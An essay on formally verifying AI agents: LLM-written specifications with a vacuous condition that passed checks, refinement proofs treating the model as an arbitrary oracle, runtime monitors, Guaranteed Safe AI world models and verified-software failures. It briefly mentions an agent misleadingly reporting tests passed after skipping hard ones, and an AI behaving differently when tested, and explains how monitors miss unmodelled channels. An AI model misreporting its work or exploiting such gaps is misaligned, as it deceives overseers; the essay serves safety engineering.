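When Lean lists the axioms a theorem uses, it would include the reward-learning axiom if the theorem used it. It would not list the deference and safety conditions, because they are part of a definition, so a reader has to read the definition to find them.

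### Translating rules with AI models

AI models can now write formal specifications from ordinary sentences. Consider the rule "get approval before deleting a file", and two translations:

- at all times: delete(f) ⇒ approve happened earlier
- at all times: delete(f) ⇒ approve(f) happened earlier

Both are well formed. The first lets one approval cover every later deletion. The second ties the approval to a file, but if someone restores the file, the old approval still allows the agent to delete it again.

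Dantas and colleagues found that errors of meaning are much more common than errors of form. In the studies they reviewed, leading AI models produced well-formed formulas more than 90% of the time in temporal logic, which expresses rules about the order of events, but many of those formulas did not capture the intended rule. In the Planetarium benchmark, models translate English descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. GPT-4o's translations were well formed in 96.1% of cases but correct in 24.8%. The best fine-tuned model was correct in 34.2%.

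These results come from older models on planning problems, so they are a poor guide to how often a late-2026 model would mistranslate a safety rule. But the reason for the gap remains. A parser finds malformed formulas immediately, whereas Planetarium could detect wrong meanings only by comparing each translation with a reference answer, which a company with a new rule doesn't have. Some tools reduce errors by asking the user about ambiguous phrases or by splitting a long requirement into short ones. For open-ended tasks, Dantas and colleagues found no study with an error rate in meaning below 10%.

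### A specification written without sight of the code

Moon and Varshney, whose proof lets the AI model return any action, also used AI models to write the specification and the proof. They studied PocketFlow, a small framework that runs an agent as a graph of steps. They started from a hand-written template with three conditions: the agent reads files only inside its working folder, calls only tools on an approved list, and takes no more than a set number of steps. A seven-phase pipeline adapted the template to a given program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 did most of the writing and reasoning.

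An AI model that reads a program before specifying it may just describe what the program does, bugs included, and every program satisfies an accurate description of itself. Moon and Varshney therefore gave the step that writes the safety property only the template and a description of the program's interface, not the code. A later step used the code to build the system model but could not change the property.

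They express this separation as an equation in which the property carries no information about the code, given the inputs and the AI model's weights. The equation is true by construction, but it takes the weights as given. PocketFlow's code has been public since 2024, so the AI model may have learned some of it in training, which the separation does not prevent.

Each specification then had to pass three gates before the final proof attempt. The resolution gate required the Dafny code to parse and type-check within thirty seconds. For the vacuity gate, the pipeline removed almost everything from the invariant and emptied the proofs of the supporting lemmas. If Dafny still accepted the result, the specification was too weak and failed. For the discrimination gate, an AI model inserted a plausible mistake into the proof file, and Dafny had to reject it. This gate follows IronSpec, an earlier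 method of testing specifications by deliberately introducing errors.

Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline on two programs, once with the code hidden and once with it visible. Every path through both programs passed the three gates, and Dafny accepted every final proof. Checking a path took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, and the runs with visible code used 25% to 56% more than the others because the code was part of the input.

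The first program was a file-reading agent, which fitted the template well. Withholding the code made little difference here. With the code visible, the specification gained an extra condition on the agent's history, a fixed starting point and some quotations from the source, but it did not become a mere description of the program. The experiment therefore offers little evidence about how often withholding the code prevents a specification from merely describing the program.

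The second program answers questions by retrieving documents. Its sensitive action is reading a document, which it records in a list called docs_read after checking the document against a list called allowed_docs. The template had no such lists. Its nearest equivalents were tool_calls and allowed_tools, with the condition:

- for every t in tool_calls: t ∈ allowed_tools

When the code was withheld, the AI model used tool_calls to represent the documents the agent had read. Its rule for reading a document added one item to tool_calls and required that item to be in allowed_tools. The names were wrong, but the condition still restricted which documents the agent could read. Whether the deployed program checks its list is a question about the system model.

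When the code was visible, the AI model correctly did not count reading a document as a tool call. It left tool_calls unchanged at every step, so the list was empty in every reachable state and the condition on it was vacuously true. No other condition mentioned documents. The specification passed all three gates, and Dafny accepted a proof that would still have been valid if the agent could read any document. The AI model wrote in a code comment that the program has no list of approved tools, so a reader of the specification could have noticed the gap.

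The gates missed the empty condition because they test the proof as a whole. The vacuity gate requires the proof to fail when the invariant is emptied, and it did. But the empty condition played no part in the proof, so the failure came from other parts that depended on the invariant, such as the match between the length of the agent's history and its step count.

Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every list in a safety condition is non-empty in at least one reachable state. This would have flagged tool_calls. It would also have flagged the list of files read, which is rightly empty because this program never reads files, so somebody would have to judge each warning. If the program had called a single approved tool, tool_calls would have passed the check even though the documents were still unprotected.

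### What each check can catch

In a mutation test of a specification, the tester deliberately breaks the program or its system model and runs the proof again. If the checker still accepts the proof, the specification does not forbid that fault. A vacuity test looks for conditions that hold only because their premises are never true. In a review, a person compares the specification with what was meant. The three flawed email rules show how these methods differ.

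| Flaw | Mutation test | Vacuity test | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule covers attachments only | Catches it if the tester tries pasting data into a message | Misses it | Catches it if the reviewer thinks of pasting |
| Sent is always empty | Catches it: removing the approval step changes nothing | Catches it | Often misses it, because the formula looks right |
| "Compliant" is defined as "never leaks" | Catches it: no change to the program affects the proof | Misses it, since compliant agents can exist | Catches it if the reviewer opens the definition |

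The choice of mutation matters. Moon and Varshney changed only the proof file. If they had deleted the document check from the system model of their second program, the proof would still have gone through, which would have exposed the empty condition.

Another safeguard is a coverage test. In *AutoAssumption*, Sadalski, Guo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to formalise 89 published algorithms and required every line of program logic to correspond to a statement in the formal account. A line that records a document in docs_read would probably have failed this test, because nothing in the specification corresponded to it. Their method has the opposite weakness to Moon and Varshney's. It takes its definitions from the code, so a mistake in the code becomes part of the definition. To protect against this, the code must also meet a separate requirement, which an AI model proposes for a whole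 field. The researchers keep the requirement if they can use it to formalise a random sample of existing algorithms, which favours requirements that existing algorithms already meet.

Human review becomes impractical for very large projects. The mathematical library built by Fountoulakis and colleagues contains 1.7 million lines of Lean, mostly written by AI agents, so other agents do much of the reviewing. One agent writes a statement without trying to prove it. Others check separately whether the statement implies the textbook claim, which catches statements that are too weak, and whether the claim implies the statement, which catches those that are too strong. For riskier claims, an agent that has not seen the textbook translates the Lean back into prose, and another compares that prose with the original.

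The reviewers also examine the definitions behind each statement, including those in other files. The agent that writes the proof cannot alter the statement or its definitions. If a definition turns out to be wrong, every statement whose meaning depends on it goes back for review. This procedure would have had a good chance of catching the reversed deference condition. An agent that opened the definition of ≿ might also have noticed that q could equal p. Fountoulakis and colleagues acknowledge that the reviews are judgements, not proofs, and that separate reviewers can make the same mistake. That risk is greater if every reviewer is a copy of the same AI model.

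A textbook also makes review easier than it is for most safety rules, because a theorem's assumptions usually appear somewhere in the book, even if only in the surrounding text. The company with the email agent has only one sentence, so a reviewer with a question about it must ask the company.

### Properties that depend on meaning

Moon and Varshney limit their method to properties that are easier to formalise, those of the agent's actions and their arguments, the recorded events and the state of the system. Examples are a ban on payments over 100 dollars and limits on network connections, file deletion and changes to monitoring software. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, non-deception and non-manipulation, because these depend on what the agent's output means. The statement "the tests passed" can stop being true a day later, and even while it is true, it can mislead a reader who doesn't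 know that the agent skipped the hardest tests.

Part of truthfulness can still be formalised if the agent reports in a fixed format. Suppose it must choose between report(passed) and report(failed), and a trusted program records the latest test result:

- report(passed) ⇒ last_result = pass

This is a condition on an action and a state, and a small program can enforce it by blocking false reports. A program can also check that every quotation in a document appears in the cited source, or that every figure matches the database. These checks rule out particular falsehoods, but the agent can still leave something out, or quote accurately and draw the wrong conclusion.

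Other tools work on the text itself. Moon and Varshney point to BEAVER, which computes guaranteed bounds on how likely an AI model's output is to satisfy a constraint, such as following a format or containing no leaked personal data. Once a text breaks the constraint, adding more text must never repair it. For example, once a customer's telephone number has appeared, no later words can remove it. This makes the constraint resemble a safety property. However, BEAVER only bounds a probability, and a constraint against leaking personal data needs a formal definition of personal data. Checking the output against a list of telephone numbers is easy, but checking for a description that would let a neighbour identify the customer is not.

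The agent's interface largely determines which kind of property a developer has to specify. If the agent can act only by sending one of twenty approved replies, the rule about customer data becomes a condition on those twenty texts, which a person can read in advance. If the agent can write anything, compliance with the rule again depends on what the text means. The same is true of a general command line, where an action's effect depends on a program the agent writes. A narrow interface makes the specification easier to get right but prevents the agent from doing much of what the company wanted it for.

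## Whether the system model matches the deployed system

The proof that an agent makes at most ten web requests was short because the simplest system model contained one number, n, which changed only when the program forwarded a request. In a real computer, n is a pattern of electric charges in a memory chip. On some chips, an attacker who repeatedly reads certain rows of memory can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows and flip a bit, a technique known as Rowhammer. If n is 8, which is 1000 in binary, flipping one bit makes it 0. The program then forwards ten more requests, so the agent makes eighteen in total. The proof is still valid for the system model, in which only the program can change n.

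A theorem about a system model therefore establishes nothing by itself about a machine. Kang and Kim's fourth condition is that the machine can do only what the system model can. People have to support this condition with measurement, inspection and experience with similar machines. That support can be excellent, as for most memory chips most of the time, or very poor, as for the human immune system.

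### Fetzer's argument and the replies

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that this gap makes a completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance "not even a theoretical possibility". He was arguing against Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, who had claimed in 1969 that everything that happens when a program runs can, in principle, be deduced from its text. Fetzer replied that an algorithm is a logical structure whose properties follow from its definition, but a running program causes voltages to change in a physical device. People learn what causes do only from experience, which never gives certainty.

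In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) accused Fetzer of attacking a goal nobody held, since nobody had promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. They added that people had already applied formal methods to compilers, operating systems and processors. Fetzer replied that those are physical things too. He wrote that absolute verification is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, so physical systems allow only relative verification, which is never conclusive. He was right about this, and his critics had more or less conceded it by denying that they had ever claimed otherwise.

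In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise called the confusion of a mathematical model with the thing it describes the "Fallacy of Identification". He argued that program verification, like the rest of applied mathematics, gives conditional results: the theorem describes the machine if the model fits it. Astronomers' predictions of orbits depend on a model in the same way, and people still consider them worth making. Barwise thought that models of computers were better than average, because people build computers and know how they work.

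The mathematician Richard Dudley then noticed that Barwise had left out the words "in any given environment" when quoting Hoare, who had apparently allowed for the environment after all. Barwise replied that the missing words only moved the ambiguity to "environment", which can mean the actual hardware and operating system or a mathematical description of them.

People still try to refute outright Fetzer's claim that proofs about real running programs are impossible. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, observes that a specification which is always true holds of every program, so at least one such proof exists. This does refute the claim, but only because such a specification requires nothing of the machine. Hähnle, in *Program and Code*, more helpfully uses "program" only for the mathematical object and "code" for what runs.

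*Deductive program verification (a practitioner's commentary)* (1992) argued that a proof about an algorithm cannot be relevant to running code, because real computers break the proof's assumptions. This claim can be tested, since if it were true, verified software should fail about as often as other software, and in the same places.

### Errors in verified software

The best-known test, from 2011, used Csmith, a program that Xuejun Yang and colleagues wrote to generate random but valid C programs. They compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results, since any disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown errors to compiler developers.

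One of the compilers was CompCert, which comes with a proof that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. Yang and colleagues found errors in the optimisation stages of every other compiler, but none in CompCert's proved ones after about six years of processor time. They did find errors in an early CompCert stage that had no proof, and two more that came from its formal description of the PowerPC processor. To reserve a large block of memory, the compiler produced an instruction containing a number too big for the 16 bits available in the real instruction. The formal description had no such limit, so the proof succeeded anyway. The assembler, a separate tool, rejected the instruction before it could reach a machine.

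In 2009, a team led by Gerwin Klein verified the C code of the seL4 operating-system kernel. The team found about 160 errors in the process, only about a tenth of which testing had also caught. It was unusually open about what it assumed to be correct: the C compiler, several hundred lines of assembly code, the code that starts the machine, the handling of the processor's caches, and the hardware. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler by proving that the compiled kernel behaves as the C code does. That proof in turn assumes that the formal description of the processor's instructions is accurate, an assumption that had failed for CompCert.

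Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for errors in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three finished systems that let several computers cooperate on shared data. By reading the code and testing it, they found 16 errors, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the unproved code that connects the protocol code to the network, the disk and the operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in the tools that run the verification. None was in the proved protocol code. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, mentions a specification that may be too weak because it leaves open whether the system carries out a request at most once. If a client resends a payment request because the reply got lost, a server that meets this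 specification may make the payment twice.

These studies are old, and the systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined were research prototypes. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* (2026) provides newer evidence of a different kind. It reports errors in several hand-written implementations of Raft, a protocol for keeping copies of data in agreement. Raft's design has a formal specification, but nobody proved that these implementations match it. Antithesis sells testing, so it has an interest in the result, though it also credits the specification with preventing a great many errors.

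The proved parts held up remarkably well under attack, which shows that proofs are relevant to running code. The record also suggests looking for problems where the verified system meets its environment. For a compiler or a kernel, that environment consists of a processor, some memory and a few devices that engineers built to a written standard. It is far larger for an AI agent that runs a power station or orders chemicals.

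### The Guaranteed Safe AI architecture

Barwise wrote that users and surroundings are much harder to model than a computer or the solar system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious proposal for modelling them anyway. Its architecture has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, so it is a system model that includes the surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model.

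A verifier needs a world model to check outcomes, such as whether anybody gets hurt. Without one, it can check only how outputs relate to inputs, for instance that a controller never commands more than a certain voltage. The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier can examine its proposed actions one by one. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker assurances than a proof, such as a bound on the probability of harm.

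They argue that testing alone cannot replace such a model. They suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing that distance without a failure, and one that fails three times as often still has a 5% chance. The inference also depends on road conditions staying the same, and other drivers may behave more aggressively once they get used to self-driving cars. A capable AI might even recognise that it is being tested and behave accordingly.

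Engineers already write world models by hand where the environment is simple enough. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues proved safety properties of part of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, assuming that aircraft respond correctly to its advice and have no mechanical faults. For more complex environments, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI models could write the world model as a readable program for experts to audit, or learn a range of theories from data. The most demanding option is to prove that the world model follows from the laws of physics.

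A world model need not be exact. Suppose an AI controller drives a warehouse cart towards a wall and must never hit it. An exact model of the brakes would include the wear of the pads, the load and the state of the floor. A cruder model assumes only that the brakes reduce the cart's speed by at least 4 metres per second every second. From a speed of v metres per second, the cart then stops within v²/8 metres, so at 8 metres per second it needs at most 8 metres. A theorem proved from this model still applies if the cart stops in only 5 metres, because the model allows any braking at least as strong as the assumed minimum.

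Defenders of the architecture call such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything the real system does and more. The same method can handle people if the world model allows a set of possible human behaviours and the verifier checks every one. However, the cart will often brake earlier than it has to, and if the set of human behaviours is wide enough to be safe, the verifier may reject nearly everything the AI proposes. The method also fails completely when the real system falls outside the allowed range. If a wet floor means the brakes slow the cart by only 3 metres per second each second, it needs 10.7 metres to stop, and the theorem no longer applies to it.

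Dalrymple and colleagues propose including uncertainty about the world model in the guarantee. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, then a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. However, someone has to estimate ε, and an opponent who can steer the system towards cases where the model is wrong can make any estimate based on ordinary use worthless.

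### The dispute over world models

Andrew Dickson, one of the architecture's main critics, argued in 2024 that it requires science that does not exist. Proofs work on symbols and fully stated rules, and physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of rules. He pointed to self-driving cars, on which companies have spent heavily. Their developers do use formal methods, but they verify properties of the software's simplified model of the road, and no car comes with a proof that it will not crash.

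Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the architecture and of an earlier proposal with the physicist Max Tegmark, replied that the basic science is complete where it matters. He argued that known physics predicts every experiment at the energies and gravitational fields of everyday life, and that each engineering discipline adds its own models. Other critics answered that engineers use measurements to choose their approximations case by case, and that someone who knew only the fundamental laws could not work out how water freezes under high pressure. Omohundro is probably right about the laws, but they are not much use in the proof for the warehouse cart, which needs a premise, obtained by measurement, about these brakes on this floor.

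Omohundro has a better argument based on bridges. Millions of them stand because engineers follow design rules and know the range of conditions in which the rules hold, and a proof assistant could check that an AI's design follows them. But the rules work for designers who want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could probably satisfy every rule and still produce a bridge that falls, and so could an AI searching for the cheapest design that passes. Omohundro accepts that present rules would not withstand a powerful opponent. He wants proofs that cover every attack open to a stated class of opponents, which makes the description of that class another premise of the proof.

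The sharpest disagreement was over Tegmark and Omohundro's suggestion that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove their products safe for people. Dickson objected that this would mean simulating a virus inside a human body for years. In 2022 a leading research group simulated one very simple cell for twenty minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all more complicated. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, put the gap at a thousand years of progress in microbiology, partly because biologists do not know what much of human DNA does.

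Omohundro responded with a weaker requirement, that the machine refuse any sequence without a digital signature from an authority that had approved it. The proof would cover only this check and the hardware that protects it, which is far more feasible but leaves the biological question to the authority. Other defenders proposed a cautious biological test that would reject any sequence whose proteins might help a virus enter human cells, even if that blocked some useful therapies. This test avoids simulating a body, but a sequence can do harm in other ways, so passing would not show that it is harmless. Predicting how the proteins interact is also itself a scientific problem.

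Dickson's objection about initial data is easier to answer. He argued that even perfect rules are useless without a detailed description of the starting state, and noted that researchers at Google had needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of a human brain. Exact predictions need that detail, but proving limits on a system's behavior may not. For example, a weight of mass m on a frictionless spring of stiffness k, at distance x from its resting point and moving at speed v, has energy ½mv² + ½kx², which never changes. If we know that this energy is at most E, we can conclude that x never exceeds √(2E/k), without knowing where the weight started or simulating its motion.

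The reply works wherever such a law exists. Nobody has found one for human minds, and when critics asked how to write a sound overapproximation of human psychology, the architecture's defenders largely narrowed their claim. They recommend it for electricity grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists can describe well and that do not depend much on what one individual does, but not for chatbots.

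Hatfield-Dodds is a software tester who maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs. He objects that even a small AI model, with a few billion parameters, is far too big for verification tools, and that treating its rounded computer arithmetic as exact makes any conclusion irrelevant. This objection does not apply directly to the architecture, because the verifier checks the AI's outputs rather than its parameters. His other main objection, which does apply directly, is that somebody must still show that the world model matches reality. He would rather have people spend that time working out directly what could go wrong.

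Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this. They wrote that every safety method assumes something about the world, and that a world model at least makes the assumptions explicit. This is an advantage because people can test, criticise and share explicit assumptions, though the assumptions may still be false. Dalrymple and colleagues also argued that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then accurate world models must be possible. That may be true, but nobody may be able to read or audit the AI's own understanding, and they themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate.

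Dickson pointed out that a buyer with a flawless proof about a DNA machine still has to know that the machine on the bench is the one described in the proof, with the same circuits and no hidden additions. Defenders suggest cryptographic signatures that tie a proof to a particular system, and hardware that erases its keys if anyone tampers with it. These would make inspections less frequent, but somebody would still have to inspect the factory that makes the hardware.

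Omohundro reported that several experts predicted in 2024 that AI systems would prove theorems as well as a person with a PhD by 2026. At the time, the best systems solved 63% of the problems on a standard test made up largely of competition mathematics. AI systems have since exceeded the forecast. In October 2026, according to Kang and Kim, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an internal AI model that had worked on roughly four thousand problems. Many came with Lean proofs. Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Claude, followed in November.

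Omohundro also warned that AI systems would soon search for flaws in computer infrastructure, and the breach of July 2026 confirmed this. The breach equally supports Dickson's warning about models, because the testers' model left out something that a deployed component could do.

Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs but not much with modelling and specification until it was superintelligent. He was too pessimistic about software, since Moon and Varshney's AI models wrote both the specification and the system model of two small agent programs, though with one serious gap. His forecast has held so far for biology and human behaviour, and there is no public example of a drone or a DNA machine with the kind of guarantee he doubted. Omohundro thought that good theorem provers would lead to many safety applications. They have instead made proofs easy to produce, while system models remain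 scarce.

### Checking assumptions while the system runs

A guarantee that depends on a cart's brakes is more trustworthy if something checks the brakes. Dalrymple and colleagues want people or programs to be able to monitor the relevant parts of a world model during operation. The architecture's defenders describe a monitor that compares sensor readings with what the world model allows. If the two disagree, the monitor transfers control from the AI to a simpler backup.

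Hatfield-Dodds approves of such monitoring but finds it odd to pair it with a guarantee, since monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The objection is fair when the guarantee is advertised as unconditional. But monitoring naturally complements a conditional guarantee, because it can reveal signs that the condition has failed.

A monitor can also make the proof easier. In the black-box simplex architecture, nobody has to prove that the AI controller is safe. The monitor checks only that the backup controller could still keep the system safe after the AI's next command.

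Suppose the cart is moving at 8 metres per second and the AI commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The monitor checks commands every half second. By the next check, the cart would have travelled 4.25 metres and reached 9 metres per second. The backup would then need up to 81/8 ≈ 10.1 metres to stop the cart. The monitor therefore allows the command only if the wall is at least 14.4 metres away. Otherwise, the backup brakes immediately.

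The invariant is that the distance to the wall is at least v²/8, which rules out a collision. Braking and every command the monitor allows preserve it, so if it holds at the start, it holds throughout a run of any length, whatever the AI requests. Proving this requires analyzing only half a second at a time.

The monitor still assumes the minimum braking. If it allows the command at 14.4 metres and the floor is wet, so that the brakes slow the cart by only 3 metres per second each second, the cart hits the wall at about 4.5 metres per second. The monitor could measure the braking directly, but once the backup is braking hard, the measurement comes too late. A better plan is to test the brakes gently every few minutes and lower the speed limit when they weaken. This detects worn pads and a floor that is wet everywhere, but not a patch of oil just in front of the wall.

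*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) describes the same difficulty for a self-driving car that its makers approved for certain conditions. While driving, the car must keep checking whether visibility, sensor confidence and the state of the road are still within those limits. It must also work out how a change affects safety, which Zou stresses is harder than prediction. A model trained on past journeys may have learned that fog and collisions go together. But to choose a speed, the car needs to know how much a given loss of visibility would increase the danger at each speed, and past correlations may not show this.

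A monitor can miss violations of other assumptions. If a Rowhammer attack changes the request counter to 0, a monitor that reads the counter finds a legitimate value. It could detect the change by keeping a second copy of the counter elsewhere in memory, but only if its designer had thought of memory errors. A channel missing from the system model is usually missing from the monitor as well, because the same people design both from the same list of channels. If a component has an ability that the model omits, its behaviour matches the model until somebody uses that ability.

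A broken sensor can also hide a mismatch between the model and the deployed system. The fault is easy to notice if the sensor returns nothing, but harder to notice if it returns plausible wrong values, and neural networks often make perception errors of this kind. A second sensor, like a second proof checker, helps most if it fails for different reasons. Two cameras in the same fog are likely to fail together, and readings taken in clear weather may not reveal this.

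Very small error probabilities are impractical to confirm for a different reason, which is the number of observations needed. Suppose a guarantee assumes that the world model is wrong in at most one step in a million. Even with a monitor that detects every error, confirming that bound with 95% confidence would take about three million steps without an error. If conditions change during that time, the early steps are no longer evidence about the later ones.

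## Guarantees that let the AI answer anything

The AI model is usually the hardest part of an AI system to describe mathematically. It may have billions of parameters, and its output may depend on a web page its developers have never seen. One method of verification therefore assumes nothing about the model. The proof treats it as an arbitrary-answer oracle and shows that the ordinary software acting on its answers produces only permitted effects, whatever the answers are.

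The idea is older than AI agents. Moon and Varshney compare it to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when active control fails, and to a relief valve, which opens at a set pressure regardless of what caused the pressure to rise. Brooker (2026) argues for a similar arrangement but proves no theorem. An AI model's reasoning affects the outside world only through tools, such as those that write files or make payments, so he would put a strict, deterministic layer outside the agent to limit which tools it can call and what it can do with them.

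### Typed actions and boundary events

Suppose a library has an AI agent that looks up museum opening hours for its readers. It may fetch pages from three museum websites, and at most ten pages per question. A parser turns the AI model's text into a typed action, a value from a fixed list of forms. Here the only form is Fetch(site, page). The software then handles the action by either sending a request to a website or doing nothing, and either outcome is a boundary event.

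The list of forms does not exclude every forbidden request. A request for a page on a bank's website still fits the form Fetch(site, page), so the AI model can issue it and the software has to block it. No form covers deleting a file, so the AI model cannot issue that request at all. Moon and Varshney write that "an agent that cannot issue an action cannot succeed at it," and so recommend leaving dangerous actions off the list.

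Because the AI model is an oracle that can return any answer, the verifier would have to consider every site and page the library's agent could name.

### The theorem step by step

The theorem uses two descriptions of the same software. The abstract description is short enough for a person to read and easy to prove safe. The concrete description is closer to the program that will run. Each has a set of states, a starting state, and a rule for which event and next state can follow when an action arrives. Both use the same list of actions.

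For the library's agent, the abstract description could count the pages fetched so far, while the program counts down the pages still allowed:

| | Abstract description | Concrete description |
|---|---|---|
| State | n, pages fetched | r, pages still allowed |
| Start | n = 0 | r = 10 |
| When a fetch succeeds | The museum is listed and n < 10 | The web host is listed and r > 0 |
| Event | A page comes from museum m | A request goes to host h |
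| Next state | n + 1 | r − 1 |
| In all other cases | No effect, n unchanged | No effect, r unchanged |

Each description also has a policy, which is a condition on the states before and after a step, the action and the event. The abstract policy is that a page comes only from a listed museum, and only if n was below 10. The concrete policy is that a request goes only to a listed host, and only if r was above 0.

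The theorem's first premise is abstract safety, which means that every step of every abstract run obeys the abstract policy, for any sequence of actions. In this example, the premise follows from the table, because the abstract description allows a fetch only when the policy does. Proving it for a more complicated description would require an invariant.

The other premise is refinement, which connects the two descriptions. The developer defines which abstract states match which concrete states, and does the same for events. Here the states match when n + r = 10, and the events match when h is the host of museum m, or when both events are "no effect". Refinement then requires three things:

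- **The starting states match.** They do, because 0 + 10 = 10.
- **Every concrete step has a matching abstract step.** Suppose n + r = 10 and the program sends a request. Then r was above 0, so n was below 10 and the abstract description allows the fetch. Afterwards n has risen by 1 and r has fallen by 1, so they still add up to 10. If the program refuses, the abstract description refuses too.
- **The abstract policy implies the concrete policy for matching steps.** If n was below 10, r was above 0, and if the museum is listed, so is its host.

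Moon and Varshney combine these premises by induction. In any run of the program, whatever actions the AI model chose, the starting state has a matching abstract state. Each step of the program then has a matching abstract step with the same action, which leads to another pair of matching states. Repeating this builds an abstract run with exactly the AI model's actions. Abstract safety covers every sequence of actions, so each abstract step obeys the abstract policy. By the last refinement condition, each step of the program then obeys the concrete policy.

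The AI model can choose its actions at random or adapt them to everything it has read. Each run still produces one sequence of actions, and the theorem covers every possible sequence.

If the programmer had mistakenly allowed a fetch when r ≥ 0, the program would send an eleventh request at r = 0. The matching abstract state has n = 10 and allows no fetch, so the program's step would have no match and Dafny would reject the refinement proof.

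The theorem also requires both descriptions to define what happens for every action in every state. Otherwise, a developer could leave out the case of an unlisted website, and the description would contain no run in which the program contacts such a site, even though the real program has to do something when the request arrives. Moon and Varshney represent a refusal as an event with no effect, so the proof covers refusals too.

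### From the theorem to the deployed program

So far the conclusion applies only to events in the concrete description. To extend it to the deployed system, Moon and Varshney add complete mediation as a premise, which they call "effect exclusivity". It requires every effect the agent can have on the outside world to pass through the verified software and appear as one of the modelled events. If this premise holds, every such effect obeys the concrete policy.

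The library has to establish this premise by inspecting its computers for other routes, such as a network connection that the agent's process can open itself. Moon and Varshney name three sources of a safety failure, of which Dafny catches only the first: a refinement proof that fails, an effect that bypasses the modelled events, and a policy that leaves out something people wanted.

The trusted base contains the policy, the definitions of matching states and events, the mediation boundary, Dafny and its compiler, and the small parsers that turn the AI model's text into typed actions. A parser needs only to return a value of the right type and have no outside effects of its own. If it misreads a request for one museum as a request for another, the reader gets the wrong opening hours, but the software still checks the resulting action.

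### The verified PocketFlow program

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a small framework that runs an agent as a graph of steps. Each step ends by selecting a labelled arrow, and a loop follows that arrow to the next step. They verified this loop for an interface with four kinds of action. Their policy restricts file reads, tool calls and steps.

The Dafny proof also derives three conditions on the program's records, which hold at every point of every run:

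- every path in read_paths starts with workspace_root
- every tool in tool_calls is in allowed_tools
- step_count ≤ max_steps

The conditions on the records would be weak on their own. A program could read any file, record only the permitted ones, and still satisfy the condition on paths. The main theorem is stronger because it restricts the events themselves. The conditions on the records follow because the program records only permitted events.

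The rule about paths depends on what "starts with" means. If it means a letter-by-letter match, a rule that allows the workspace /notes would also allow a neighbouring folder called /notes-old. David and colleagues assume that file paths are already in a standard form when they reach their monitor, which avoids some such confusions but leaves the conversion to unverified code.

The step limit restricts how an agent works. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Hermes has a budget for its loop, while Pi has no limit on turns and no check for being stuck or spending too much. Pi's documentation presents these omissions as deliberate, so to get the PocketFlow guarantee, its developers would have to add a limit they decided against.

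Dafny translates the verified loop into Python, and the guarantee holds only if the agent acts solely through that translated code. Running PocketFlow as downloaded does not provide the guarantee. Moon and Varshney tested the translated code with both permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. This is a useful check on the compiler, but because the test relies on the records, it cannot detect unrecorded effects.

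The interface is also small, with only four kinds of action. Moon and Varshney expect a larger interface to need correspondingly more proof cases, and they have not yet tried the method on a large framework such as LangChain or on an interface with dozens of kinds of action.

### The monitor theorem

David and colleagues prove a simpler theorem about a richer policy. Their monitor keeps a security-testing agent within its contract. They describe each event by its class (network access, file access or running a program), its parameters, its time and the agent responsible. The monitor admits an event only if it meets five conditions, given the events already admitted.

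The library's rules fit this scheme well. Suppose the agent may now also post the opening hours it finds on the library's online noticeboard:

| Condition | Requirement | For the library's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The target is in the permitted set | A listed museum or the noticeboard |
| Allowed | The kind of event is on the allowed list | Reading from museums, posting to the noticeboard |
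| Not forbidden | The event is not on the forbidden list | No file access and no running of programs |
| Budget | Past costs plus this cost ≤ the limit | At most ten museum pages |
| Disclosure | Each declared flow of data goes to an approved place | Opening hours may go to the noticeboard, a reader's question nowhere |

If an event is on both the allowed and the forbidden list, the ban takes precedence.

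Let P be any finite sequence of events that the agent proposes, and let Run(P) be the events that the monitor admits. The theorem is that Run(P) always satisfies the contract. The proof, much like the one for the request counter, is by induction on the length of P. A blocked event leaves the record unchanged, and an admitted event has met all five conditions given the record so far.

The proof is this short because the monitor checks exactly the conditions that define the contract. Lean checks that the induction is valid given the definitions, but the proof doesn't connect them to a separate program, because David and colleagues developed the formal model and left the monitor's implementation to others. Moon and Varshney have a narrower policy, but they prove that a more detailed description meets it and generate code from that description.

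### The duties that Lean does not check

David and colleagues list three requirements that a deployment must meet for their theorem to apply. Each real effect must have a correct description as an event. Each event must reach the monitor before the effect happens, and a refusal must prevent the effect. The description must also include every data flow that the contract is supposed to control.

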